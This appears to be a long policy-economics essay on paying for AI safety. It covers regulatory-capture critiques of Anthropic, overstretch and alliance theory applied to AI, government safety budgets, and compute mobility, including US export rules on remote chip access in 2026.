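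Banks, hospitals and public agencies often have to check a supplier's security before they can buy. Security spending lets a developer that passes sell in a market that others can't enter. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a count of the contracts that any frontier developer won or lost for this reason. Buyers also tend to check how a supplier handles their data, but they have less reason to pay for research on controlling future models, because they would get the same protection if another customer paid for it.

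Safety and security work probably earns a company the most when it makes today's products more reliable, such as by preventing reward hacking or data theft. Delaying a more capable model earns it less, because most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Unless rivals delay too, the company alone pays for that benefit.

### Common rules and rivals' costs

Critics see commercial self-interest behind the calls for common rules. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has made a similar charge. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that leading companies can afford large legal teams and would write rules that shut others out. Anthropic's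 timing has added to the suspicion. The company suggested a conditional slowdown in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics have long called warnings about AI's dangers "doom marketing", because they also advertise how powerful the products are.

The economics behind the charge is sound. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. A rule that cost every developer $100 million a year would take 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $500 million in sales. If some start-ups gave up and Anthropic's sales rose by 1% as a result, its revenue would grow by about $680 million. If a quarter of that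 were profit, the company would gain $170 million, more than the $100 million the rule cost it.

Whether this happens depends on how legislators write the rule. Amodei's proposals cover frontier developers, so a start-up that makes videos would probably be exempt. The cost would fall on OpenAI, Google and the other large developers, which can afford it, and on any smaller company about to join them. Le Pogam's argument is strongest for these smaller companies. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add little to such a company's legal bills, but audits and embedded evaluators could cost it nearly as much as they cost a company a hundred times its size. A rule whose costs rise with the amount of compute a developer uses would do less to keep smaller companies out of the frontier.

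A speed limit could help a leader even if it slowed every company equally. If every company progressed at half speed, a two-point lead on Epoch's index would last about 15 weeks instead of seven, giving the leader more time to sell the best model. Developers not bound by the limit, including Chinese ones, would catch up faster.

Gan's model supports the reply that a shared rule removes the penalty for slowing down alone. Someone who sincerely wanted to slow the race would therefore ask for a common rule, as would someone who wanted to burden rivals.

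The companies can't simply agree on a slowdown either. Competitors that jointly delay better products can leave customers with worse models at higher prices, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei has suggested that governments host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Such an exemption would need outside supervision, since companies could use a safety agreement to hide an agreement to compete less.

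Since both motives lead to the same request, the details of what a company asks for and does are a better guide to its motive. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay before any law required them. A company that wanted only to burden rivals would have had little reason to accept them, although the publicity has some value and Anthropic can easily afford the cost.

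Amodei's position on state laws is harder to interpret. He opposes a broad federal ban on them and wants national rules to set a minimum. Companies that seek protection through regulation often prefer a single national rule that also shields them from lawsuits, and he rejects that shield. But a large company can cope with 50 sets of state rules more easily than a small one can.

If a company supports a rule only when the rule favours it, its support should change with its competitive position. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, when Astra led Epoch's index, and again in November, after Claude had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index. This consistency is some evidence that his support didn't depend on Anthropic's position. But the gaps were so small that Anthropic may have expected to gain from a slowdown both times.

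Better evidence would come from choices that hurt Anthropic's business more. It could support a rule that bound it more tightly than its rivals, pay for testing tools that smaller developers could use for free, or keep its own limits after Congress rejected a law that would also have bound its rivals. Once a law was in force, economists could also check whether fewer developers reached the frontier and whether prices rose. Those results would show how much the law protected the leaders, whatever their motives.

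## What lets a leading government keep paying

The United States government could pay for AI safety and security long after Anthropic or OpenAI had run out of cash, because it can tax a whole economy and borrow against future taxes. Even so, leading states have struggled to afford their position. A common explanation is overstretch, which means that their commitments cost more than their economies could support. Whether this could happen with AI depends on how fast the costs grow and which of them political leaders will accept.

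### The overstretch argument

In *War and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin argues that a dominant state expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brings in. After that, he argues in the chapter *Equilibrium and Decline* (1981), the cost of preserving its position tends to rise faster than its capacity to pay. The state has to fund armed forces, allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the international economy. Gilpin counts this spending as a drain because it doesn't add to what the economy can produce.

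Paul Kennedy, a historian at Yale, traced the problem through five centuries in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). In Porter's summary (*Was Paul Kennedy Right?*, 2015), a great power has to divide its wealth between investment, defence and consumption. A rich country that neglects defence is vulnerable to predatory states, as China was in the nineteenth century, while one that spends too much on defence stagnates, as the Soviet Union did. Kennedy warned that the United States had taken on its obligations when its share of world output was considerably larger, and that it could no longer defend all of them at once. He expected a gradual relative decline, which sensible leaders could make smoother.

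The argument comes down to two growth rates. If a state spends a share b of its output on staying first, and that cost grows at a rate c while output grows at a rate g, then after t years

share of output = b × ((1 + c) ÷ (1 + g))^t.

Suppose the state starts by spending 5% of output, its costs grow by 4% a year and its economy grows by 2%. The share rises to 6.1% after ten years and 13% after fifty. If the growth rates are swapped, the share falls to 1.9% after fifty years, although the state spends more money every year.

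### Two superpowers

The Soviet Union is the best case for the theory. In *Rubles* (1985), a set of since-declassified papers, the CIA estimated that defence took about 14% of Soviet gross national product, compared with 7% in the United States. The two programmes were similar in size in 1983, at $235 billion for the Soviet Union and $204 billion for the United States. The Soviet share was twice as large mainly because the Soviet economy was much smaller.

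The CIA expected modernisation to raise Soviet defence costs by as much as 4% a year for a decade, while the economy might grow by only 2%. By the formula above, the defence burden would rise from 14% to 17% of GNP, and defence would absorb nearly a third of all the growth in output. The share of GNP also understated the problem, because the armed forces took more than a quarter of the country's machinery and competed with civilian industry for precision machine tools, high-quality metals and electronic components.

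Estimates of Soviet military spending as a share of GNP are rough. An earlier CIA paper, *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, had put it at less than 8%. By 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, the Soviet defence minister was claiming 3%, Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9%, and American intelligence agencies estimated 15% to 17%.

It is also unclear how much defence spending contributed to the Soviet decline. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found some evidence that it "modestly contributed", but they put more weight on the falling return on additional capital. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later identified a statistical error that had substantially affected their results, so the study is weak support for any precise figure.

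The Soviet military budget grew steadily for 20 years while the economy slowed. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) doubted that foreign threats explained much of this growth and pointed to the leaders' own priorities, which the decision-making system kept in place. A government with firm enough political control can sustain heavy spending for a long time, even when it harms the economy.

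The American record fits the theory less well. Rostow (1988) pointed out in *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies*, a hostile review of Kennedy's book, that the military share of American GNP had fallen from 13.2% at the peak of the Korean War to 8.9% in 1967 and 6.5% at the end of 1987. It had been lower still in 1979, at just under 5%. Kennedy knew of the trend but thought it left out the growth of other economies. Rostow answered that most of this growth was in countries that were allied to the United States or shared interests with it, so it didn't add to what America had to defend against.

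Cox (2023) writes in *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy’s The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* that the national debt had grown from $997 billion to $2.85 trillion under President Reagan, which made Kennedy's warning plausible at the time. But soon after Kennedy's book came out, the Soviet Union collapsed and the American economy grew strongly for eight years, which seemed to favour Rostow. Cox and Porter both think Kennedy looks better over a longer period, because economic weight has since moved towards Asia. However, this defence makes Kennedy's theory hard to prove wrong, because it predicts slow relative decline at some unspecified time and allows good leaders to delay it.

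### Military spending and growth

Gilpin's argument depends on protection draining the economy. If military spending slowed growth severely, a leading power would weaken its economic base every time it paid to defend its position. Most countries' experience doesn't show so large an effect. Alptekin and Levine's *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* combined 169 estimates from 32 studies and found a very small positive effect on growth. The results varied with the countries, the period and the statistical method.

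An average like this can hide large differences between countries. Rostow noted that Taiwan spent a larger share of its output on defence than the United States and still grew much faster, while Britain's economy deteriorated as its military burden fell. Growth can also make a large military budget affordable, so heavy spending isn't necessarily the cause of fast growth.

Research spending has a better record than total spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10% increase in government research funding for an industry or firm led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. The additional private research from defence funding also raised productivity.

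Companies might spend more in the industries that governments choose to support, without either's spending causing the other's. To account for this, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which are less likely to depend on a particular industry's prospects. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as well as individual French firms.

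In an industry where the government funds $1 billion of research and companies fund $5 billion, another $100 million of public money would bring in $250 million to $300 million of private money. This calculation doesn't carry over to AI safety, where public budgets are very small compared with private research. It would imply that doubling one of those budgets raises private spending by thousands of times the budget's original size. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that every public dollar leaves companies with less to invest.

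Moretti and colleagues also found that public research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. A leader that funds better chips or algorithms may therefore help its followers. This matters less for safety research, since the leader also benefits if foreign developers avoid accidents.

### Why the largest ally pays most

When one country's spending protects others, those countries have less reason to spend. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) works out the consequences for NATO. Deterring an attack is a public good because protecting another ally costs little or nothing extra, and an ally that doesn't pay is hard to exclude.

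Suppose a large and a small country both benefit from safety research, and the world already spends Q billion dollars a year on it. Another $1 billion of research is worth $20 billion ÷ Q to the large country and half as much to the small one. Each country pays for more research as long as the next billion is worth at least $1 billion to it.

| Case | Large country pays | Small country pays | Total |
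|---|---|---|---|
| Large country alone | $20 billion | – | $20 billion |
| Small country alone | – | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Both, deciding separately | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Best total for the two together | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |

When the countries decide separately, the large one stops at $20 billion. Another billion would then be worth only $0.5 billion to the small one, so it contributes nothing and still gets a third of the benefit. Total spending is also too low, because the next billion would be worth $1.5 billion to the two countries together.

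Other splits are possible, but the one in the last row points to the solution. If the countries agree to share each additional dollar of cost two to one, in proportion to their benefits, both want to keep paying until the total reaches $30 billion. Without such an agreement, the small country has a strong bargaining position, because the large one can hardly threaten to stop paying when it would lose the most.

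NATO in 1964 roughly fitted the model. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, the United States had 60% of the members' combined GNP and paid 71% of their combined defence budgets. It spent 9.0% of its GNP on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members with figures, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

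Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its war against the independence movement in Angola, which served a purely national purpose. An ally pays more when its spending brings benefits it doesn't have to share. American forces also had tasks outside NATO, so part of the gap between 60% and 71% may not have been a gift to the allies.

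#### Safety research as a common good

A published method for keeping AI systems under control works in every country, so the model predicts that the country with the most at stake will pay for most of it. The United States accounts for 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House figure quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Other governments could wait for American results, leaving the world with too little safety research even if the American government spent what was best for Americans.

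Britain, like Portugal, seems to have spent a lot for its size. In 2023 Britain, whose economy is about an eighth the size of America's, gave its AI safety taskforce an initial £100 million. A year later, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent. Britain may have wanted benefits of its own, such as expertise inside government, early access to models and influence over international rules. American companies also do a lot of safety research themselves, which gives their government less reason to pay for it.

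The model fits a slowdown less well than it fits research. Each ally's defence spending makes the others safer, and none of them minds that. A leader that slows down also makes others safer, but it gives up part of its lead over a rival. Zeckhauser (2015) later summarised the model's central result by saying that a player twice as big benefits twice as much. A leader that cares about its position relative to China has to weigh that benefit against the lead it would give up, so it may restrain itself less than a smaller country would like.

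### What governments spend on AI

Public spending on AI safety started very small. The table compares some government announcements from 2023 to 2025 with one year's gross domestic product (GDP, which is close to GNP). The amounts were announced at launch and some cover several years, so current budgets will differ.

| Government | Purpose | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Up to $10 million | 0.00003% |
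| United States | National AI research computing, proposed by an official task force (2023) | $2.6 billion over six years | 0.01% |
| United Kingdom | Safety taskforce, now the AI Security Institute (2023) | £100 million | 0.004% |
| United Kingdom | Public compute (2025) | £1 billion | 0.03% |
| European Union | Fund for very large AI computing centres (2025) | €20 billion | 0.1% |
| China | National AI investment fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | 0.04% |

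The EU and Chinese funds are mainly for building AI capacity, and the EU also expects private partners to contribute. The table leaves out the EU's AI Office, Chinese safety research and any secret spending on security, so it doesn't show how the four governments rank in how much they care about safety. It does show that all of the safety items, and most of the compute items, are small fractions of what a single company spends.

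Anthropic's $69.8 billion in commitments for the next 12 months is about 0.2% of American GDP and 7,000 times the American institute's launch budget. Even if the institute's budget has grown a hundredfold since 2024, it is still less than 2% of those commitments.

A much more ambitious programme would also be affordable. Nevo estimated that facilities able to withstand attacks by the strongest states would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the government spent $30 billion on them over five years and another $10 billion a year on safety research, the total would average $16 billion a year, or 0.05% of an economy of about $30 trillion. In 1987, the United States spent more than 120 times that share of its economy on defence.

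Gilpin's argument depends more on how fast spending grows than on its level. If the programme's share of GDP doubled every year, it would pass 1% early in the fifth year and match defence spending's 1987 share just under three years later. Some costs could grow quickly, because monitoring gets more expensive as companies run more models, and attackers will try harder to steal better models. Doubling for seven years is an extreme assumption, but AI companies' spending shows that rapid growth can last for several years.

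### Taxes, debt and private money

History suggests that governments can raise more revenue than a fixed economic base would imply. *Guns and butter*, by Marzian and Trebesch, covers 114 surges in military spending in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments paid for wartime surges mostly with debt and for smaller peacetime ones with a more even mix of debt and taxes.

Many of the new taxes stayed. The German science news service idw reports that more than a decade after rearmament began, average tax revenue was still 20% to 30% above its original level, and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. Some of the increase probably had other causes, since many governments also took on pensions and health care in this period. Still, the lasting increase suggests that a state's capacity to pay depends partly on what its citizens will tolerate.

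Borrowing would easily cover an AI programme of this size. At 5% interest, borrowing the whole $80 billion would cost the United States $4 billion a year. Federal debt held by the public is about as large as a year's GDP, so a rise of one percentage point in the average interest rate on that debt would eventually cost about $300 billion a year, or 75 times as much. Rising interest costs could lead Congress to cut safety budgets along with everything else, even though safety spending would have added almost nothing to those costs.

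Economists disagree about how much growth a government gains by borrowing to spend on defence. In a survey reported in the Kent Clark Center's *The Economics of Rearming*, only 29% of the American experts agreed that a substantial increase in defence spending, funded largely by debt, would measurably boost growth over five years, compared with 60% of the Europeans. Most members of each panel had their own region's economy in mind, and the two regions' public finances differ. Ethan Ilzetzki of the London School of Economics says in the Kiel Institute's *Guns and Growth* that governments can contain the costs of a military build-up if they do it right. He doesn't think Europe should let fears of economic disaster decide its defence budgets.

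Unlike most defence spending, nearly all spending on AI also comes from private companies. As long as investors finance Anthropic, the American government gets Anthropic's safety research and security work almost for free. A slump in AI investment would reduce both the companies' safety budgets and the government's tax revenue, so officials might have to replace private spending when they had less money to do so.

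Even a rich government can't immediately buy everything a safety programme needs. Suppose it offered to pay for 20% of Anthropic's compute, so that the company could do safety work without taking chips from research. Based on commitments for the next 12 months, that would cost about $14 billion a year, less than 0.05% of GDP. But if chip factories were already at full capacity, the government would be bidding against other developers and customers for the same chips. The Soviet armed forces' demand for machine tools created a similar shortage, although chips are easier to move and to buy abroad.

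### The president's refusal

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, and his reason is competition with China, not the federal budget. Kumari, citing Reuters, reports that he stressed the importance of keeping the American lead and said "whoever wins AI wins". Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also attributes his position to fear of losing ground.

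Because the president wants to maintain or widen the American lead, some safety and security measures are much easier to get than others. Protecting model weights costs money but may widen the lead. Safety research requires money and some chips. A mandatory delay costs the Treasury almost nothing, but it sets American companies back by months, which matter more to the president than money.

Trump's concern has a basis, since stopping completely for seven months could use up the American lead even if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. But diverting 20% of a leader's compute sets it back by only about one month, so fear of China is a weak argument against most safety spending, though a strong one against a long halt.

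Political support can also change faster than a tax base. A serious accident might turn voters against fast development within days, while an election or a new Chinese model could make a careful president less patient. The Soviet case shows how long a government can sustain a policy its leaders consider essential. American safety policy lacks a comparable commitment, because the administration's main tool, the White House accord, is voluntary.

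### Paying for safety through the tax code

One proposal is meant to fund safety without requiring the president to slow AI development. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. The companies keep the profits, while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. Ordinary regulation could correct this, but politicians reject it because it seems to burden only American firms.

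Under their alternative, the government would give companies a tax credit for safety research, offer customers incentives to buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers, spending the money on public safety programmes.

Suppose the credit is 30% and a company is considering a $1 billion safety project that would prevent losses worth $800 million to the company and far more to everyone else. The company would lose $200 million on the project without the credit, so it would turn the project down. The credit cuts the company's cost to $700 million, which would leave it $100 million ahead.

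Much of the money could go to research that would have happened anyway. If a company already spends $1 billion and a 30% tax credit persuades it to spend another $200 million, the credit costs the Treasury $360 million if it covers all the spending, but $60 million if it covers only the increase. The existing American research credit already covers only spending above a baseline, which makes it cheaper but more complicated.

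Defining safety research would be a bigger problem. A company would try to claim as much of its work on reward hacking as possible as safety research, and auditors would have no agreed line between safety and product development to check the claim against. Someone would also have to decide which developers are unsafe before taking back their benefits, so the proposal would still need some regulation.

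A tax credit is worth little to a company with no taxable profit unless the government pays it in cash. This matters for OpenAI, which has large losses. The credit could pay the researchers who test a model during a six-week delay, but it wouldn't replace the sales or the lead the company lost in those weeks.

Even so, the proposal would suit current politics better than a speed limit would. If American developers claimed the 30% credit on $10 billion of research a year, it would cost $3 billion, or 0.01% of GDP. Congress could present it as help for American companies in the race with China. But if the subsidy left companies with more money for chips, it might speed up the race, as safety rules without a speed limit do in Gan's model. The credit would probably fund more safety research than the market provides but give no one more time to use the results.

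### Whether the limit is fiscal or political

In late 2026, the limit on US spending is political. The government could multiply any plausible safety budget many times before the cost approached 1% of GDP, and the evidence on military spending gives little reason to expect serious economic harm at that level. Britain has less room to spend, but its safety institute is also a tiny part of the government's budget. Smaller states that want their own frontier compute face a fiscal limit, since a single company's annual compute bill would equal 2% of GDP in a $3.5 trillion economy.

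Kennedy's theory could still become relevant if governments took over the companies' compute costs as well as their safety work. A state that owned the data centres would have to replace chips every few years to keep up with a rival doing the same, much like the rising costs Gilpin described. Investors carry that risk for now, and agreeing to a slower pace is the scarcest contribution the American government can make.

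## How compute differs from fixed national resources

The great powers in the overstretch debate drew much of their strength from land, minerals and people, most of which stayed where they were. A country that leads in AI depends on compute, much of which companies can move by shipping chips abroad, renting them on another continent or building their next data centre in a different country. Chips also become outdated within a few years. A leader that makes AI development slower or more expensive at home may therefore lose the source of its strength faster than an oil state would, but it can also rebuild it faster.

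### What can move and what cannot

The table compares the parts of compute with three older sources of national power, which are oil fields, farmland and population. The rows for these three are broad generalisations.

| Resource | How fast it can move | Who can block the move | How soon it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Days or weeks | Governments at both ends, chip makers and sellers | 3 to 6 years |
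| Data-centre buildings | Cannot move; a new one takes about 2 to 3.5 years | Planners, governments, local voters | About 15 years |
| Grid connections | Cannot move; a new one takes 1 to 10 years | Utilities and regulators | Slowly, while power is scarce |
| Chip factories | Cannot practically move; copying one takes many years | Equipment makers and their governments | As newer processes overtake its own |
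| Capital | Days | Investors, banks, governments | Does not age |
| Remote access | Almost at once | Data-centre operators, the US government | Immediately: unused hours are gone |
| Model weights | Hours | Their owner, until someone publishes or steals them | Months |
| Oil fields | Cannot move, though the oil can | The host government | Decades, as they run dry |
| Farmland | Cannot move | The host government | Hardly at all, with care |
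| Population | Years, through migration | Governments at both ends | Over a working life |

Most of the cost of building a data centre is for equipment that can be moved. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites a Bank of America estimate that servers, chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the total. This equipment costs roughly the same everywhere. The other 20% pays for the building, cooling and power supply, without which the chips are useless.

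The United States and China are short of different inputs to compute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is finding power, not a glut of compute. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, but it can't make many good ones. China therefore has plenty of the resources that are fixed to its territory and is short of chips, which can be moved by cargo plane.

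Model weights move even more easily than chips, and governments have struggled to decide what to do about them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added an export control on the weights of advanced closed models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence for exports to every country, with some exceptions. BIS later said it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Other export controls can still affect a model, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

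### Why new sites matter more than old chips

Suppose the world's installed compute doubles every six months. In a year it is four times as large, so the chips running today make up only a quarter of it. In general,

share of today's chips after t months = 2^(−t/d),

where d is the doubling time in months.

The six-month doubling time is an assumption, and it is shorter than the nine months Epoch AI measured for the capacity of newly sold AI chips. Epoch AI's figure covers sales rather than the installed stock, but if sales grow steadily for several years, the stock comes to grow at the same rate. Today's chips would then make up 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two, or less if their owners scrap some of them.

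The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute. If only half of all new chips went there from now on, its share would fall to 60% in a year and 54% in two, even if no existing chips moved. If owners instead shipped a fifth of the chips already in the United States abroad, but kept putting three-quarters of new ones there, the American share would drop to 60% at once and then recover to 69% within a year.

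The same arithmetic weakens a common comparison with oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country hosting even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could gain leverage like that of an OPEC member, if it could credibly threaten to switch the machines off. But oil left in the ground is still there next year, while a data centre left idle for a year loses that year's work and perhaps a quarter of its chips' useful life. Customers would also put their next chips elsewhere. A country with 5% of the world's compute that received no new chips would have 2% a year later, so it could probably use the threat only once.

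### The Carnegie data-centre model

To study what decides where new sites go, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, which is large but no longer big enough to train a frontier model. They used construction costs, running costs, taxes, revenue and the time needed to open the centre to estimate its value in ten countries over 12 years, including its resale value. The inputs came from public data, equity research and interviews. They estimated that such a centre would be worth about $10 billion in the United States. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

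| Change to the American data centre | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
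| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |

A centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A year's delay costs far less than a year's revenue because it mostly postpones income and spending rather than cancelling them. Electricity takes up only a small share of revenue, under 5% in the model's main case. By these figures, a company should accept double the American power price if that lets it open a year earlier.

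The main conclusion, that time to power matters most, depends partly on which changes one compares. A three-month delay costs less than a 50% rise in electricity prices, and losing state tax incentives costs almost as much as a six-month delay. India's 20-year tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible data centre, about the same as opening a year early. Time ranks first because it varies so much between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that going from project approval to first operation takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

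Individual projects vary even more. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a smaller centre in Mumbai. The estimates also leave out site selection and early permitting, when local opposition may delay a project most.

The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States, which ranks second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second. But demand matters more than any of these differences. A 5% increase in revenue raises the centre's value by 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead over the United States.

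Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than individual figures. They also want democracies to speed up permits and grid connections, a policy their result supports. For a developer in a close race, the model may even understate the value of time, since it includes a data centre's earnings but not the value of a few weeks' lead to the company training models there.

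### Grid connections and the Gulf

The longest waits are usually for a grid connection. The Carnegie study cites figures from the International Energy Agency and local reporting that put the wait for a new data centre at up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Northern Virginia and five to seven in Britain, but under three in Malaysia. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres.

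Developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, mostly with gas turbines, which can let a data centre open a year or more sooner. OpenAI did this for part of its Abilene site. This power usually costs more, and the largest sites are hard to supply this way. GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, has sold everything it can make through 2028, so the shortage is moving from grid connections to turbines.

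The Gulf states offer American companies a way around these limits. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, and OpenAI plans a large Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. But data centres are easy targets, and in March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's military has also publicly threatened the Stargate site.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking and modelled it separately. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States in a short war, which they model as a six-month delay, 10% higher costs for everything except IT equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. In a long war, with a year's delay and a 1% premium, it falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth place. Even the long-war case may underestimate the added cost, because the study also cites an estimate that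 war insurance in the Gulf had risen to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That is five times the higher premium, although an owner might insure only part of a site.

The Gulf generates too little electricity to replace the United States as a host for AI data centres. Its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. AI data centres worldwide may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

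### Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad

#### How the rental market grew

American export controls have followed the buyer for several years. Since November 2023 a company with its headquarters in China has needed a licence to obtain Nvidia's best chips anywhere in the world, even through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). (Group D:5 is the American list of countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.)

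BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. IFP estimated in October that overseas rental would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, with three-quarters of the rented compute in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. IFP's 2027 estimate was based on the assumption that no new rule would be introduced.

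In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain chips to China by replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that one condition was that recipients screen their own customers, so that banned users could not reach the chips remotely. The same month, the House of Representatives moved in the opposite direction by passing a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill would upset almost 20 years of industry practice. The Senate had not passed it by late November.

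#### The November rule

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre anywhere outside the United States now needs a licence to give companies from China or other D:5 countries access to more than a set amount of advanced American computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. By comparison, OpenAI's Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 much faster chips at the end of 2025.

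The licence requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts renting installed chips to a Chinese developer above the limit, its operator needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned centres are not exempt from this part of the rule. The rule also covers remote access that someone else uses to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

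A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that BIS considers these countries the most likely places for chips to be illegally diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything it has now done. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already banned this kind of rental, which would surprise many companies that built businesses on it. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence by 17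 February to continue.

#### The first effects

The market reacted within days, and capital and chips proved quick to move away from China too. Sellers of Nvidia chips told smaller cloud companies to drop all their Chinese customers if they wanted more chips, and began looking for other buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have served China, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers reconsidered financing chips that Singapore's Aolani Cloud would buy to serve ByteDance.

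Losing overseas compute would affect some Chinese developers more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas centres than their Chinese rivals do. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to hurt first, because they affect the later training of existing models, while limits on renting compute affect the long pretraining runs for the next models.

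ChinaTalk notes that the 16-fold American advantage already counts the compute Chinese developers rent abroad. If they lost 24% of their compute, the ratio would rise to about 21, which would add roughly 1.3 months to the American lead at IFP's exchange rate. That is slightly less than the six weeks Anthropic may lose through its delay. The estimate assumes that the leading developers rent the same share of their compute as the country as a whole and find no replacement.

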